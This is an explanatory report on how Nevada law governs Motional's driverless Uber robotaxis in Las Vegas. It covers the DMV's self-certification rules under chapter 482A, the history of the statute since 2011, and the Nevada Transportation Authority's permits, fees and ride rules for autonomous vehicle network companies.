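# Nevada's rules and approvals for Motional's driverless robotaxis in Las Vegas

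## What started in Las Vegas, and which terms and agencies matter?

Motional's robotaxis are computer-driven electric cars that carry paying passengers in Las Vegas with nobody in the driver's seat. Motional, an American company controlled by South Korea's Hyundai Motor Group, began the driverless service with the ride-hailing company Uber on 2 December 2026. Nevada law allows such a service, and two state agencies make the main decisions about it. The Department of Motor Vehicles (Nevada DMV) regulates autonomous vehicles and their technology, while the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA) regulates companies that sell passenger transport. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards. Local governments have only narrow powers.

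### The service that began on 2 December

Uber customers in Las Vegas have been able to ride in Motional's cars since March 2026. At first, each car had a safety driver, an employee in the driver's seat who watches the system and can take over. Since 2 December, the cars on offer have had no such employee aboard. The car is a Hyundai Ioniq 5, an electric crossover. The Uber app has no separate robotaxi button. Customers who request an UberX, Uber Electric, Uber Comfort or Uber Comfort Electric may get a robotaxi at the same fare as a conventional ride, according to a company statement reported in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* (Nam, 2026).

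Riders can decline a robotaxi. When Uber (2026) announced the March service, it said the app would notify riders each time it matched them with a robotaxi and let them accept it or switch to an ordinary car. Riders kept that choice after the safety driver was removed. Dnistran, in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*, describes a prompt that riders can dismiss if they prefer a human driver. Those who want a robotaxi can turn on a setting under "Ride Preferences", which raises the odds of a match but doesn't guarantee one.

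Uber tells customers to unlock the car from the app and says up to four people can ride. Recorded audio explains how to use the seat belts, and the rider starts the trip by confirming it in the app or on a touchscreen in the car. The screen then shows the route and the traffic signals, pedestrians, cyclists and construction cones that the sensors have detected. In March, Motional directed riders to human support through the Uber app for help that the screen can't provide.

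The service covers parts of the Strip, Downtown and Town Square. The Strip is the stretch of Las Vegas Boulevard lined with large casino hotels, Downtown is the older centre around Fremont Street, and Town Square is a shopping district near the airport. On the Strip, the cars use designated pick-up points; in March Uber named the ride-hailing zones at Resorts World and at Encore at the Wynn. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) lists the same three areas for the December launch and adds, citing the technology news site TechCrunch, that the cars do not yet go to the airport, where the terminal operator also has a say. The initial coverage also excludes highways, according to AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reporting.

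Rides are available from noon to 10 p.m. every day, which are short hours for a city where visitors are out around the clock. TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) points out that a robotaxi used for close to 24 hours a day recovers its costs faster than one that stands idle. Motional plans to extend its hours and expand to more cities.

The number of cars is less clear. On launch day, Modern Robotics & A.I. had seen no fleet size from either company. Dnistran writes of "a handful of vehicles", and AiSeek reports fewer than two dozen in the app at the start. A Motional spokesperson told Dnistran that the company had a year-end target of several hundred cars across Las Vegas and Pittsburgh. That target is a poor guide to how many cars might be available to customers on the Strip, because it includes cars for testing and development, and Motional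 has only a research operation in Pittsburgh, with no clear date for driverless cars there. AiSeek reports that Motional plans to expand in Las Vegas in 2027, but that rapid growth depends on cheaper sensors and computers and on a new vehicle platform, which Motional expects to develop with Hyundai.

Motional says it has logged more than one million autonomous miles in Las Vegas. Nam describes them as test driving during a pilot that began in 2022 with safety operators in the driver's seat. According to AiSeek, Motional has not disclosed what share of the miles its cars drove with nobody aboard. The total doesn't show how often a safety driver had to step in or how the cars perform without one.

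### Motional, Hyundai and Uber

Motional develops the software and sensors that drive the car. Hyundai, which makes the Ioniq 5, and Aptiv, a vehicle technology supplier, set it up as a joint venture in 2020. Aptiv ended its funding in early 2024, and Motional cut about 40% of its workforce that May. Hyundai put in another $1 billion and became the majority owner. In the week of the launch, Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, conceded that the group is "lagging behind" Tesla and Chinese vehicles in self-driving and said it would catch up in two years.

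Customers order the ride through Uber's app. Uber works with several makers of autonomous vehicles instead of developing its own system, and in Las Vegas its app also offers cars from Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon. Motional supplies the car and its driving system but has no consumer app, so the public can reach its cars only through Uber. This division matters because Nevada regulates the vehicle and the sale of the ride separately.

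Motional was not the first company to charge for driverless rides in the city. TechSpot reports that Zoox began offering paid rides in August 2026 and that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, followed in September. Tesla lists Las Vegas among its next destinations on its website.

### What "Level 4" means

Motional's Ioniq 5 is a Level 4 vehicle under J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the car may help with steering and speed, but a human has to watch the road throughout. A Level 3 system drives itself in certain conditions but may need a human to take over. A Level 4 system also drives only in set conditions, but it handles its own failures without a human, so the driver's seat can be empty. A Level 5 system does the same in all conditions.

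The *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that together perform all of the driving within those conditions. It includes the sensors that detect a pedestrian and the computers that decide to brake. Some of the safety credentials in the launch publicity concern only the rest of the car. Hyundai's statement cites a five-star rating from NHTSA and the top award of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. The Korean-language report *현대차그룹 모셔널, 라스베이거스서 우버로 '완전 무인' 로보택시 영업 개시* (홍, 2026) makes clear that both belong to the mass-production Ioniq 5 on which the robotaxi is based. The NHTSA stars come from crash tests, so they are relevant to a passenger in a collision but don't measure how well Motional's system avoids one. Chung expects NHTSA and the ratings company J.D. Power to start evaluating autonomous vehicles only in two to two and a half years.

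The "set conditions" are called the *operational design domain*: the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. The service area is where a company offers rides. A responsible operator keeps the service area inside the design domain, but may make it much smaller for non-engineering reasons. For example, a missing airport stop could reflect a missing permission. The cars already carry passengers in the dark for more than five hours a day in early December, when the sun sets in Las Vegas at about 4:30 p.m., so the service hours of noon to 10 p.m. are not a daylight limit.

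The last term, *minimal risk condition*, is the reasonably safe state, such as a full stop, that a vehicle must reach if its system fails. The word "reasonably" matters because a car stopped in the middle lane of Las Vegas Boulevard on a Saturday night is still in danger.

On a hypothetical trip from Resorts World to Fremont Street, the automated driving system takes the car north on ordinary streets, avoiding Interstate 15, and does all the steering, braking and signalling. The trip stays within the operational design domain as long as the streets, traffic speed and weather are of the kind Motional designed the system for. If an important sensor fails near Sahara Avenue, a person could be prompted to take the wheel in a Level 3 car. The Ioniq 5 has no driver to take over, so the system itself has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, perhaps by turning into a side street and stopping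 at the kerb with its hazard lights on. The system is Level 4 because it can do this without human help. A storm that floods the road ahead could require the same manoeuvre even with every sensor working, if the design domain excludes standing water.

AiSeek reports that, according to Motional, its remote employees do not steer or drive the robotaxis but can offer guidance, such as a recommendation to avoid a particular road. In the flood, an employee might suggest another route, but the automated driving system would still have to drive it.

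*Fully autonomous vehicle* and *driverless* mean different things. The first is Nevada's legal term for a vehicle whose system is designed for Level 4 or 5, whether or not a person is in the driver's seat. *Driverless* describes a trip on public roads with no human in the vehicle who is there to drive or supervise. A Level 4 Ioniq 5 with a safety driver is therefore fully autonomous in Nevada's sense but not driverless. A car with an empty driver's seat may not be driverless either, because an employee could be supervising from another seat. Before the public launch, Motional wrote that people in Las Vegas might see one of its cars pass the Fremont Street Experience with nobody in the driver's seat, but that wording alone doesn't show whether an employee would be sitting elsewhere in the car.

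### Who decides what

A trip from Resorts World to Fremont Street would cross from unincorporated Clark County, which contains most of the Strip, into the City of Las Vegas, which includes Downtown. The same kind of robotaxi could serve both areas because the state sets the main rules for the car and the paid ride.

NHTSA's role is smaller than it may seem. Nam reports that the Ioniq 5 robotaxi is certified to meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve each model before it goes on sale. The certification also does not give anyone permission to sell rides in Las Vegas.

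| Body | What it decides | The question for a Motional ride |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada DMV (state) | Rules for autonomous vehicles and their technology | May this car run on Nevada's roads with nobody in the driver's seat? |
| NTA (state) | Permission to sell passenger transport, including driverless rides | May a company connect paying passengers to this car? |
| Clark County, the City of Las Vegas and the airport (local) | A narrow set of local matters, such as access to the airport | May the car pick up passengers at this particular place? |
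| NHTSA (federal) | Safety standards for vehicles and their equipment | Does the Ioniq 5, as a vehicle, meet the national standards? |

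## Does Nevada law require anyone in the driver's seat?

Nevada law doesn't require anyone in the driver's seat of a car designed for Level 4 or 5 automation, provided the car can bring itself to a reasonably safe state when its driving system fails. Other autonomous vehicles need a human operator aboard. Both rules are in *Chapter 482A* of the Nevada Revised Statutes, which lawmakers last amended in 2017. The company certifies to the Nevada DMV that its cars meet the safety condition, and the DMV does not test them.

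### The default rule and its exception

By default, NRS 482A.070(1) requires anyone who tests or operates an autonomous vehicle on a public road to have a human operator in it, seated where they can take manual control immediately and able to do so if the system fails or another emergency arises. The statute does not specify the driver's seat, so a second set of controls at another seat might satisfy the wording, but in a car with one steering wheel the rule in effect requires a safety driver.

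Subsection 2 lets a fully autonomous vehicle run without a human operator inside, with or without passengers, while its automated driving system is engaged. The vehicle must satisfy NRS 482A.080(2)(b), which requires only that it be able to reach a minimal risk condition when a failure leaves the system unable to drive within its operational design domain.

This condition adds little to the definition of a fully autonomous vehicle, except that the car must be capable of the safe fallback, not just designed for it. The exception would therefore not cover a company whose cars could not perform the fallback on the Strip.

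The chapter defines "minimal risk condition" loosely. It sets no time limit for reaching one and no preferred place to stop, so it doesn't settle whether stopping in a live traffic lane would qualify. The definition also covers only failures of the driving system, so it wouldn't apply if the car had to stop because a flooded street was outside its design domain, as could happen without any such failure.

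The law also has a drafting gap. NRS 482A.080(2) begins by requiring that a vehicle be capable of complying with Nevada's traffic laws, but this applies to vehicles that run "with a human operator". The driverless exception refers only to paragraph (b), the minimal risk clause. Read literally, the two sections require a car with a safety driver to be capable of obeying traffic laws, but not a car without one. Lawmakers can hardly have intended that, and the gap probably matters little in practice, because the DMV's testing form requires companies to certify this ability for every vehicle they list, with or without a human operator.

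Traffic laws impose many duties on drivers, so NRS 482A.200 bars anyone from reading a Nevada motor vehicle or traffic law as requiring a human driver in a fully autonomous vehicle while its system is operating it. The statute also treats the engaged system as performing the physical acts required of a human driver, except those that make no sense for a machine. If a law requires the driver to signal before a turn, for example, the system's signal is enough.

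The rider who starts the trip isn't the driver either. Nevada's traffic code generally treats the person who engages an automated driving system as the driver, but the 2017 act exempted people who engage a *fully* autonomous vehicle they do not own. A remote employee who recommends another road doesn't seem to be driving either, because the chapter defines the driving task as the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic and leaves out planning, such as choosing a destination or waypoint.

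### How the law changed between 2011 and 2017

Nevada's first law on autonomous vehicles, Assembly Bill 511, dates from 17 June 2011 (LegiScan, *NV AB511*, 2011), six years before the state wrote the driverless exception. It made Nevada the first state to authorise the operation of autonomous vehicles, according to Stinnesbeck, a researcher for the state legislature. In *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*, Calo (2011) reported votes of 36–6 in the Assembly and 20–1 in the Senate, and said he knew of no earlier law that had prohibited driverless cars.

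The 2011 act left the detailed rules to the DMV, which had to write regulations authorising operation, set safety and performance standards, and designate areas for testing. The sections listed in the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Chapter 482A* (2011) are mostly definitions, along with the DMV's duty to regulate and a special driver's licence endorsement. None concerns a human operator in the car.

The Nevada DMV's first regulations, *LCB File No. R084-11* (2012), took effect on 1 March 2012. Nevada licence holders needed an endorsement to use a car's autonomous mode, and companies needed a licence to test. Under a rule still in force, whoever causes an autonomous vehicle to engage is its operator, whether or not that person is in the vehicle. Nevada thus recognised an operator outside the car well before lawmakers wrote the driverless exception.

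Senate Bill 313, which LegiScan's *NV SB313* (2013) dates to 2 June 2013, introduced the requirement for a human operator. The requirement applied only when a company was *testing* an autonomous vehicle, as the Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.070* (2014) shows. The operator had to sit within reach of the controls, monitor the vehicle's safe operation and be capable of taking over. *Musk hiring for robotaxi in Nevada comes amid scrutiny of driverless cars* (Gentry, 2025) describes the change more broadly, as a requirement that a human operator ride along. The act also introduced the $5 million of insurance or other security that companies still need for testing.

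Assembly Bill 69 then rewrote most of the chapter in 2017. The Assembly's transportation committee had originally filed a more cautious version on behalf of the governor's economic development office. The title of that version, the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2016), included a requirement to get DMV approval before using an autonomous vehicle in the state. The final version, the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017), omits that requirement.

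The final bill extended the human-operator rule from testing to ordinary operation, so someone using a Level 3 car must also be ready to take over. But it dropped the duty to monitor the vehicle and exempted fully autonomous vehicles from the rule. It also replaced the driver's licence endorsement in NRS 482A.200 with the rule that no traffic law requires a human driver.

The same bill took away much of the DMV's power. Until then, the Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.100* (2013) required the DMV to set minimum safety standards for autonomous vehicles and restrict testing to specified areas, and let it add any other requirement it thought necessary. Lawmakers removed all three provisions, made regulation optional and barred the DMV from imposing requirements of its own. Plural Policy's *AB 69* (2017) records that the Senate passed the bill 21–0 on 4 June 2017, the Assembly agreed the same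 day and the governor signed it on 16 June.

### What a company files with the DMV

*Chapter 482A* of the Nevada Administrative Code, which contains the DMV's regulations under the statute, has separate procedures for testing and operation. Neither the statute nor the regulations define where testing ends. But testing plates authorise "solely the testing" of a vehicle, so a company selling rides to the public would seem to need the paperwork for operation.

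Before testing, the company must show it has $5 million of insurance, post a surety bond for that amount, or deposit the cash. It can combine general, vehicle and umbrella liability policies to reach the total. If it posts a bond, people it injures through fraud or a violation of chapter 482A can claim directly against the bond's issuer, up to $5 million in total. The cars also need the minimum insurance Nevada requires of any vehicle, and the testing certificate and plates become invalid if the insurance lapses.

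The company applies using the Nevada DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Registry Application* (2024). It lists each car by year, make and vehicle identification number, names the people who may deal with the DMV on its behalf, and pays $100 for the certificate and $20.50 for each new car. Once the DMV accepts the application, processing takes 7 to 10 business days, and the DMV then sends the company a testing certificate and red plates.

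The company's principal agent signs the certification on the last page of the form under penalty of perjury and initials the statements that apply. Some statements concern every vehicle, including its ability to comply with traffic laws and the federal label that Nevada also requires for registration. Others cover cars that need a human operator, which must have an accessible way to switch the system on and off, an indicator that shows when the system is driving, and an alert that prompts the operator to take over.

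For driverless testing, the agent initials two statements. In the first, which closely follows the statute, the company certifies that the vehicle can achieve a minimal risk condition if its system fails. In the second, it acknowledges that a human operator must be in the car, ready to take control, if the technology can't achieve that condition. The company must submit the form, proof of insurance or other security, and payment. It does not have to attach test results, a record of how often safety drivers intervened, a description of the operational design domain or a demonstration of a safe stop. The vehicle list has no column for cars that will run empty, and the form has no space for the date driverless running begins.

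The regulations account for test cars with nobody inside by requiring the testing certificate to be in the vehicle, where a police officer can examine it.

Operation requires less paperwork. The vehicle's manufacturer or the developer of its driving system submits a certificate of compliance, certifying that the vehicle or system meets the applicable requirements of NRS 482A.070 and 482A.080. The owner or operator then registers the vehicle much like any other car. At registration the DMV may ask for information to establish whether the vehicle is fully autonomous and what type of system it has, including whether a person can switch it to manual control.

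The Nevada DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a set of slides for state lawmakers, calls the filing for operation the "AV Certification Registry" packet. It covers a make, model and year, so one packet can cover a fleet of identical cars, but a company that installs its system in another model must file again. The Nevada DMV's *Alternative Electronic Transportation System Vehicle Certification Registry* (2023), a form for a separate class of vehicles under chapter 482B, gives an idea of how such a filing works. Its statements on running without a human operator are nearly identical to those on the autonomous testing form. A company certifies each model once, and again only if the technology changes in a way that triggers the minimal risk requirement.

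| | Testing | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| What the filing covers | Each car, by identification number | A make, model and year |
| Security under chapter 482A | $5 million in insurance, bond or cash | None beyond ordinary vehicle insurance |
| DMV fees for the filing | $100, plus $20.50 for each new car | None |
| Plates | Red testing plates; no ordinary registration needed | Ordinary registration required |
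| Condition for running without a human operator | Ability to reach a minimal risk condition | The same |

A car open to the public needs less financial security than a test car. The ordinary minimum is $25,000 for injury to one person, $50,000 for injuries to two or more people in one crash and $20,000 for property damage. The requirement is lower partly because a different chapter of Nevada law puts further insurance duties on companies that sell driverless rides.

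In Nevada, a licensed certification facility may also issue the certificate of compliance for operation, instead of the manufacturer or developer. To get the licence, the facility must certify that it has the necessary expertise, pay $300 and post $500,000 in cash or a bond. The DMV may inspect the facility and ask it to demonstrate how it will certify vehicles. A developer that can certify its own cars is not legally required to hire one.

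### Does the state approve the change, or does the company certify it?

The filings contain so little largely because of NRS 482A.100, which lets the DMV adopt regulations on testing and operation only if they are consistent with the chapter and "do not impose additional requirements" on either activity. New regulations also can't take effect for at least 180 days. The DMV may require certification, license the facilities that provide it, and make rules on plates, registration and drivers, as long as those rules don't unreasonably impede autonomous vehicles.

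The DMV would need a new law to require, for example, that every company complete 10,000 supervised miles in Las Vegas before removing its safety drivers. The statute has no such condition, so a regulation imposing one would be an additional requirement. The same applies to a road test in front of a DMV examiner or a limit on how often safety drivers may intervene.

The Nevada DMV describes its role in similar terms. Two of its officials were due to brief the legislature's interim revenue committee on 11 February 2026, according to the Nevada Legislative Counsel Bureau's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026). In the slides for that meeting, the DMV stated that it does not issue permits by level of automation and does not test or certify vehicles before testing. The slides list the filing for operation under self-certification.

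The term "certificate of compliance" suggests a stronger check than the DMV performs. The regulations use it for the document that the manufacturer, developer or facility submits to the DMV, while the slides use it for the document that the DMV issues to the company after reviewing the packet and finding that "all requirements are met". A reader who sees only the second use could mistake the certificate for a finding that the car is safe. EVMagz, a trade publication, did so when it wrote that Tesla's completed self-certification in Nevada confirmed that its system met state safety standards. The certificate confirms that Tesla made the required statement and that the DMV accepted the filing.

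The review still has legal force, because a company may not operate an autonomous vehicle until it has the certificate, and the DMV can send back an incomplete application. According to the testing form, misstating a material fact can delay or prevent the certificate. But the DMV has no safety standard of its own and doesn't collect the evidence it would need to judge whether a car can stop safely. Under chapter 482A, the company certifies that its cars can run without safety drivers, and the state checks and records the filing.

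Under the chapter, removing the safety driver isn't a separate step either, because the car's legal category stays the same. Motional needed no new decision from the DMV to empty the driver's seat on 2 December if it had already certified that the model could reach a minimal risk condition. Otherwise, it had to certify that first. The public can't simply look up whether it had, because under the regulations the DMV keeps records on the testing and operation of autonomous vehicles confidential unless the company consents to disclosure or a court orders it.

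Charging passengers for rides, however, does require the state's approval. In August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) voted on applications from Tesla, Waymo and Aviari to carry paying passengers in fully autonomous vehicles, and it attached conditions to its approvals.

People disagree about whether self-certification is enough. Jonathan Schwartz, a director of Southern Nevada's largest taxi company, told Gentry that Nevada law "is extremely permissive to automation". His company competes with robotaxis, but his description fits the text of the statute. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, takes the opposite view in *Nevada Senate Bill 395 could hinder autonomous vehicle progress*. It argues that Nevada needs no new powers because the law already prohibits driverless vehicles that break road rules or can't perform a fail-safe manoeuvre, and makes false certification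 a crime.

That argument works best against a dishonest company. The offence is *knowingly* falsifying a document, so a developer that sincerely overestimates its system doesn't commit it. An engineering team may believe that its car will always find a safe place to stop, then discover on a crowded night that it doesn't. That car would fall outside the exception in NRS 482A.070(2) whatever the company had certified, but the DMV wouldn't have tested for the problem beforehand.

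### Attempts to change the law since 2017

The driverless exception has not changed since 2017. The Nevada DMV's web page on autonomous vehicles lists bills from 2019 and 2021, but the amendment notes in the April 2026 edition of chapter 482A show no change to any section after 2017.

State senator James Ohrenschall, a Las Vegas Democrat, made the most direct attempt to require a human operator when he introduced *Senate Bill No. 395* in March 2025. The bill would have required an operator with a commercial driver's licence in autonomous vehicles with a weight rating above 26,000 pounds, and in those with more than two axles that can carry eight or more passengers. The operator would have had to sit within reach of the controls and know how to shut the vehicle off. The requirement would have run from October 2025 to September 2035.

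The bill would not have covered Motional's robotaxis, because the Ioniq 5 has two axles, takes up to four riders and weighs far less than the limit. The bill mainly concerned heavy trucks and large passenger vehicles, and if passed, it would have left NRS 482A.070(2) unchanged for ordinary cars.

The bill came closer to passing than some accounts suggest. Plural Policy's *SB 395* (2025) shows that it passed the Senate on 16 April and left an Assembly committee without a recommendation on 20 May, although Gentry wrote that it died in committee. It stayed on the Assembly's list for a final vote until 23 May, when it went to the chief clerk's desk, and it failed the next day because of a procedural deadline.

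Nevada lawmakers next meet in regular session in February 2027. Meanwhile, the state's advisory committee on traffic safety has set up a working group on Nevada's autonomous vehicle programme and laws. The group first met in January 2026 and, according to the DMV, wants to make the process and each party's responsibilities clearer to agencies, companies and the public.

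## What permit is needed to sell rides in driverless cars?

A company that sells rides in driverless cars in Nevada needs an "autonomous vehicle network company" permit from the NTA. Lawmakers created the permit in 2017 in *Chapter 706B* of the Nevada Revised Statutes, and the detailed regulations in *Chapter 706B* of the Nevada Administrative Code took effect on 30 August 2018. The NTA must issue the permit to any company that files a complete application and meets the chapter's requirements, and it may not consider the effect on taxis.

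### Which companies need the permit

NRS 706B.030 defines a network company as an entity that, "for compensation, connects a passenger to a fully autonomous vehicle" able to carry that passenger.

The permit is required only for rides provided "for compensation," so a company that offers the public free rides in its driverless cars doesn't need it, though it must still meet the DMV's rules for the vehicles. The statute doesn't define compensation or specify who must pay it, so a robotaxi company might still need the permit if a casino paid it to carry the casino's guests for free.

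Because of the phrase "connects a passenger", the requirement applies to the business that matches riders with cars through a dispatch centre, an app or other digital means. A company does not become a network company just by building the car, owning it or writing its software.

A company that charges for rides needs the permit even with a safety driver aboard, because the car still counts as fully autonomous. In the chapter, "transportation services" means trips between points the passenger chooses, which seems to exclude a driverless shuttle on a fixed loop between two hotels. The chapter also exempts carpool-matching services and certain carriers under contract to the Nevada Health Authority.

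The regulations also cover *brokers*, who sell or arrange these rides without being network companies. A hotel desk that books robotaxis for its guests might be one. Brokers must follow the chapter's rules too, but neither the statute nor the regulations create a separate broker's permit.

For the services it covers, the permit exempts its holder from chapter 706, the law for taxis, limousines and other motor carriers, and from chapter 706A, the law for ride-hailing with human drivers. This is a large commercial advantage because a network company sets its own fares and is not subject to the limit on taxi numbers. Taxi companies told the NTA in August 2026 that the state authorises about 3,530 taxis in Clark County and fixes their fares by regulation.

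### What goes into an application

Under NAC 706B.300, an applicant describes the service it will offer (including fares and rules), the qualifications and experience of the people who will run it, and the technology it will use. The applicant attaches its corporate papers, its state business licence if it needs one, and an insurance policy that names the NTA as an additional insured. The policy must provide at least $1.5 million of cover for each crash during a ride.

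The description of the technology is the only listed item about how the cars drive. The list does not include crash rates, test results or the DMV's certificate of compliance, although an application must also contain anything else needed for "a full understanding" of it. Another regulation bars applicants from including papers such as tax returns, bank statements, credit reports and "records from the Department", meaning the DMV. The drafters may have been thinking of people's driving records, but the phrase, read literally, also covers the certificate of compliance.

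An application becomes a public record when the company files it. To protect trade secrets, the company submits a complete copy in a sealed envelope and another with the sensitive passages blacked out, and it must justify each category of information it withholds. Waymo did this in 2026. Vaughn Hartung, the NTA's chairman, read the full version on 27 July and found every redaction proper, according to the NTA's papers for its August 2026 meeting.

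If something is missing from an application, the NTA has 10 business days to tell the applicant, who then has 15 working days to supply it. After that, the NTA's deputy commissioner, who runs its staff work, may ask the commissioners to dismiss the application.

### Notice, protests and the vote

The deputy commissioner normally publishes a notice within 10 working days of accepting an application. If the service is in one county, publishing in one newspaper there is enough. The notice identifies the applicant and the request, lists where the public can find the application, and sets a deadline for protests. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *2026 Public Notices* (2026) lists notices for Tesla on 5 June, Waymo on 16 June and Uber's subsidiary Aviari on 13 July.

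Anyone may protest an application, but protesting does not make them a party to the case. A protester who wants to present evidence and question witnesses must also petition to intervene, and can do so only if there is a hearing. The NTA may hold a hearing on any application, and it must hold one after a protest if a hearing would serve the public interest.

Las Vegas taxi companies tested this procedure in summer 2026. They first petitioned to intervene in Waymo's case without filing a protest, and on 28 July Hartung refused, partly because there was no hearing to join. For Aviari, eight companies that together run more than 1,000 taxis filed both documents on 13 August, the last day allowed. They made three main arguments:

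- The robotaxi fleets under consideration would far outnumber the county's taxis, whose number the state limits to keep the trade stable.
- Nevada law requires the NTA to regulate fairly and to "foster sound economic conditions in motor transportation".
- Robotaxis had caused trouble elsewhere. Waymo had recalled nearly its whole US fleet after cars entered closed highway work zones, and some of its cars had become stuck in San Francisco's 4 July crowds.

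Hartung rejected all three the next day. The limit on taxis and the economic duty both come from chapter 706, and NRS 706B.110(2) bars the NTA from applying any provision of that chapter to a network company. He also ruled that neither the statute nor the regulations make a driving system's past safety record a condition for a permit. He wrote that, at the application stage, the NTA considers only whether the application is complete and whether the applicant meets the requirements for a permit.

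Hartung's answer on competition follows almost directly from the statute, but the taxi companies' complaint about access is harder to dismiss. They had asked for a copy of Aviari's application and had not received even the redacted version by the deadline for protests. The NTA had acknowledged the request on 3 August and promised a response by 14 August, one day after protests closed. Hartung held that the right to inspect public records is separate from the permit case and gave the companies no right to a delay. But on his own reading, an objection could succeed only if it identified gaps in the application or requirements the applicant had failed to meet, and the companies had to find these flaws in a document they had not seen.

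NRS 706B.130 gives the NTA 30 days to issue a permit. The 30 days seem to start only once the NTA has received a complete application and found that the applicant qualifies, and the statute sets no deadline for that finding. Aviari filed on 10 July, and the NTA approved it 41 days later, on 20 August. At the same meeting, the NTA approved Tesla and Waymo, 76 and 65 days after their notices were published.

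After the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA) votes to approve a company, the company must still meet conditions before it gets a permit. The draft order for Aviari in the meeting papers gave it 120 days to do so. Aviari had to file its rates, proof of insurance and inspection papers for each car, and tell the NTA when its app was ready, so that staff could check the app against the law before paid rides began. The deputy commissioner could then issue the permit. When the NTA announced the approvals, it described similar conditions for all three companies and added that each must give first responders a 24-hour emergency contact. Once a company has the permit, it must start operating within another 120 days or forfeit the permit, unless the NTA allows more time.

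The permit is not the company's property, and anyone who buys it needs the NTA's approval. So does anyone who buys a majority of the shares in a corporation that holds a permit.

### What the permit costs

The application fee depends on how many vehicles the company wants to use in the first 12 months. It is not refundable.

| Vehicles in the first 12 months | Fee | Cost per vehicle if the band is full |
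|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | $6,000 | $60 |
| Up to 500 | $30,000 | $60 |
| Up to 1,000 | $60,000 | $60 |
| Up to 2,500 | $150,000 | $60 |
| Up to 5,000 | $300,000 | $60 |
| Up to 7,000 | $420,000 | $60 |
| More than 7,000 | $500,000 | No upper limit |

In every fee band with an upper limit, a company with the maximum number of vehicles pays $60 per vehicle. Companies with fewer vehicles in the same band can pay much more per vehicle. For example, a company with 20 cars pays $300 per car. Going from 100 cars to 101 raises the total fee from $6,000 to $30,000. In the top band, which has no limit, the fee drops below $60 per vehicle only when a company has at least 8,334 vehicles.

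The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) for Tesla lists a request for up to 5,000 vehicles, which puts the company in the $300,000 fee band. The authority's notice for Waymo lists a request for up to 1,000, which corresponds to a $60,000 fee. A nonprofit service for elderly or disabled people pays $200 regardless of its size.

From the second year, the holder also pays an annual assessment based on its gross revenue from robotaxi rides within Nevada. The assessment starts at $1,000 for revenue of up to $250,000 and reaches $800,000 for revenue above $16 million. Between $1 million and $16 million, it ranges from 2.5% to about 5% of revenue. It rises in steps, so a company with exactly $8 million in revenue owes $200,000, while one with a dollar more owes $400,000. The NTA may collect only what it costs to regulate these companies, and it must review the amounts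 each year.

For a large operator, the assessment soon exceeds the application fee. A fleet of 100 cars that each brought in $200 a day would take in $7.3 million a year and owe $200,000, over 30 times the application fee.

### One ride under the permit

Most of the permit holder's everyday duties concern the vehicle, the app or the trip record. The hypothetical ride from Resorts World to Fremont Street shows when each one applies.

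The company must inspect the car, or have it inspected, before its first passenger trip and at least once a year afterwards. The inspection must ensure that the car works properly and safely under chapter 482A and federal law. Chapter 706B doesn't include a checklist or require an independent inspector.

The company then sends the NTA an affidavit, a sworn statement that the car has met these requirements. In return, the NTA may issue a decal for the lower right-hand corner of the windscreen, or let the company design its own. The decal cannot be transferred to another car. The car must also show the company's name and a marking such as "AVNC", in letters at least two inches high and legible from 50 feet. A company with an approved logo can display the logo instead of its name, with "AVNC" at the rear.

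NTA staff may check the car's decal and markings whenever it is logged in to the app and either available or carrying a passenger. The same regulation forbids them to use that inspection to determine whether the car complies with chapter 482A.

The company must publish its rates and explain how it calculates fares, either on its website or in its app. It must also offer riders a fare estimate before they board, which lets them compare the price with that of a taxi.

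The company files its base rate with the NTA, and must file any new one before using it. During a declared emergency, it may not charge more than the base rate on file when the emergency began. At other times, it may charge only the rates specified in its application. The regulations don't mention surge pricing, the ride-hailing practice of raising fares when demand is high. A surge formula seems lawful if the company included it in its filed rates, but doubtful otherwise.

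The app or website must let riders request a wheelchair-accessible vehicle. If the company has none to offer, it must direct the rider to an accessible alternative, "if available". A company can therefore meet this duty without having any accessible cars in its fleet, although the regulations also apply federal disability rules for transport where relevant. A company may not charge a passenger more because of a disability, and it must have a policy against discrimination.

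The company must tell the rider the car's plate number before the rider gets in. The car may enter the loading zone at Resorts World to collect the person who ordered it, but it may not wait there to find a customer. While on call, it may not park within 50 feet of a taxi stand unless it is picking up, dropping off or waiting for a booked passenger, or has the NTA chair's permission. The company may not solicit passengers. The regulation's examples of soliciting include shouting, waving signs, ringing bells and sounding the horn.

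Under these rules, only taxis can serve passengers who walk up to a stand, so a robotaxi company has to get its customers through the app.

During a ride, the company may not deceive the rider, take the rider to the wrong place or choose a longer route than necessary unless the rider asks for it. The statute defines a "longer route" as any route other than the one with the lowest fare. It makes an exception for anything the car does in keeping with its operational design domain or technical capabilities. If Interstate 15 offered the cheapest route to Fremont Street but lay outside the car's operational design domain, the company could legally take city streets, even though the rider paid more.

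Riders pay electronically because the company may not accept cash. Within a reasonable period after the ride, the company must send an electronic receipt showing the starting point, destination, time, distance and an itemised fare. It must also tell riders how to complain to the NTA, both on its website or app and on either the receipt or a placard in the car.

The company keeps the trip record for at least three years, along with its records of inspections, complaints and crashes. The regulations let the NTA inspect or audit these records on any working day between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. But the statute requires a company to open its records only as far as the NTA needs them to investigate complaints, and doesn't require it to reveal proprietary information. A regulation can't override the statute that authorises it, so the NTA probably couldn't demand every trip record to see how the service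 was doing.

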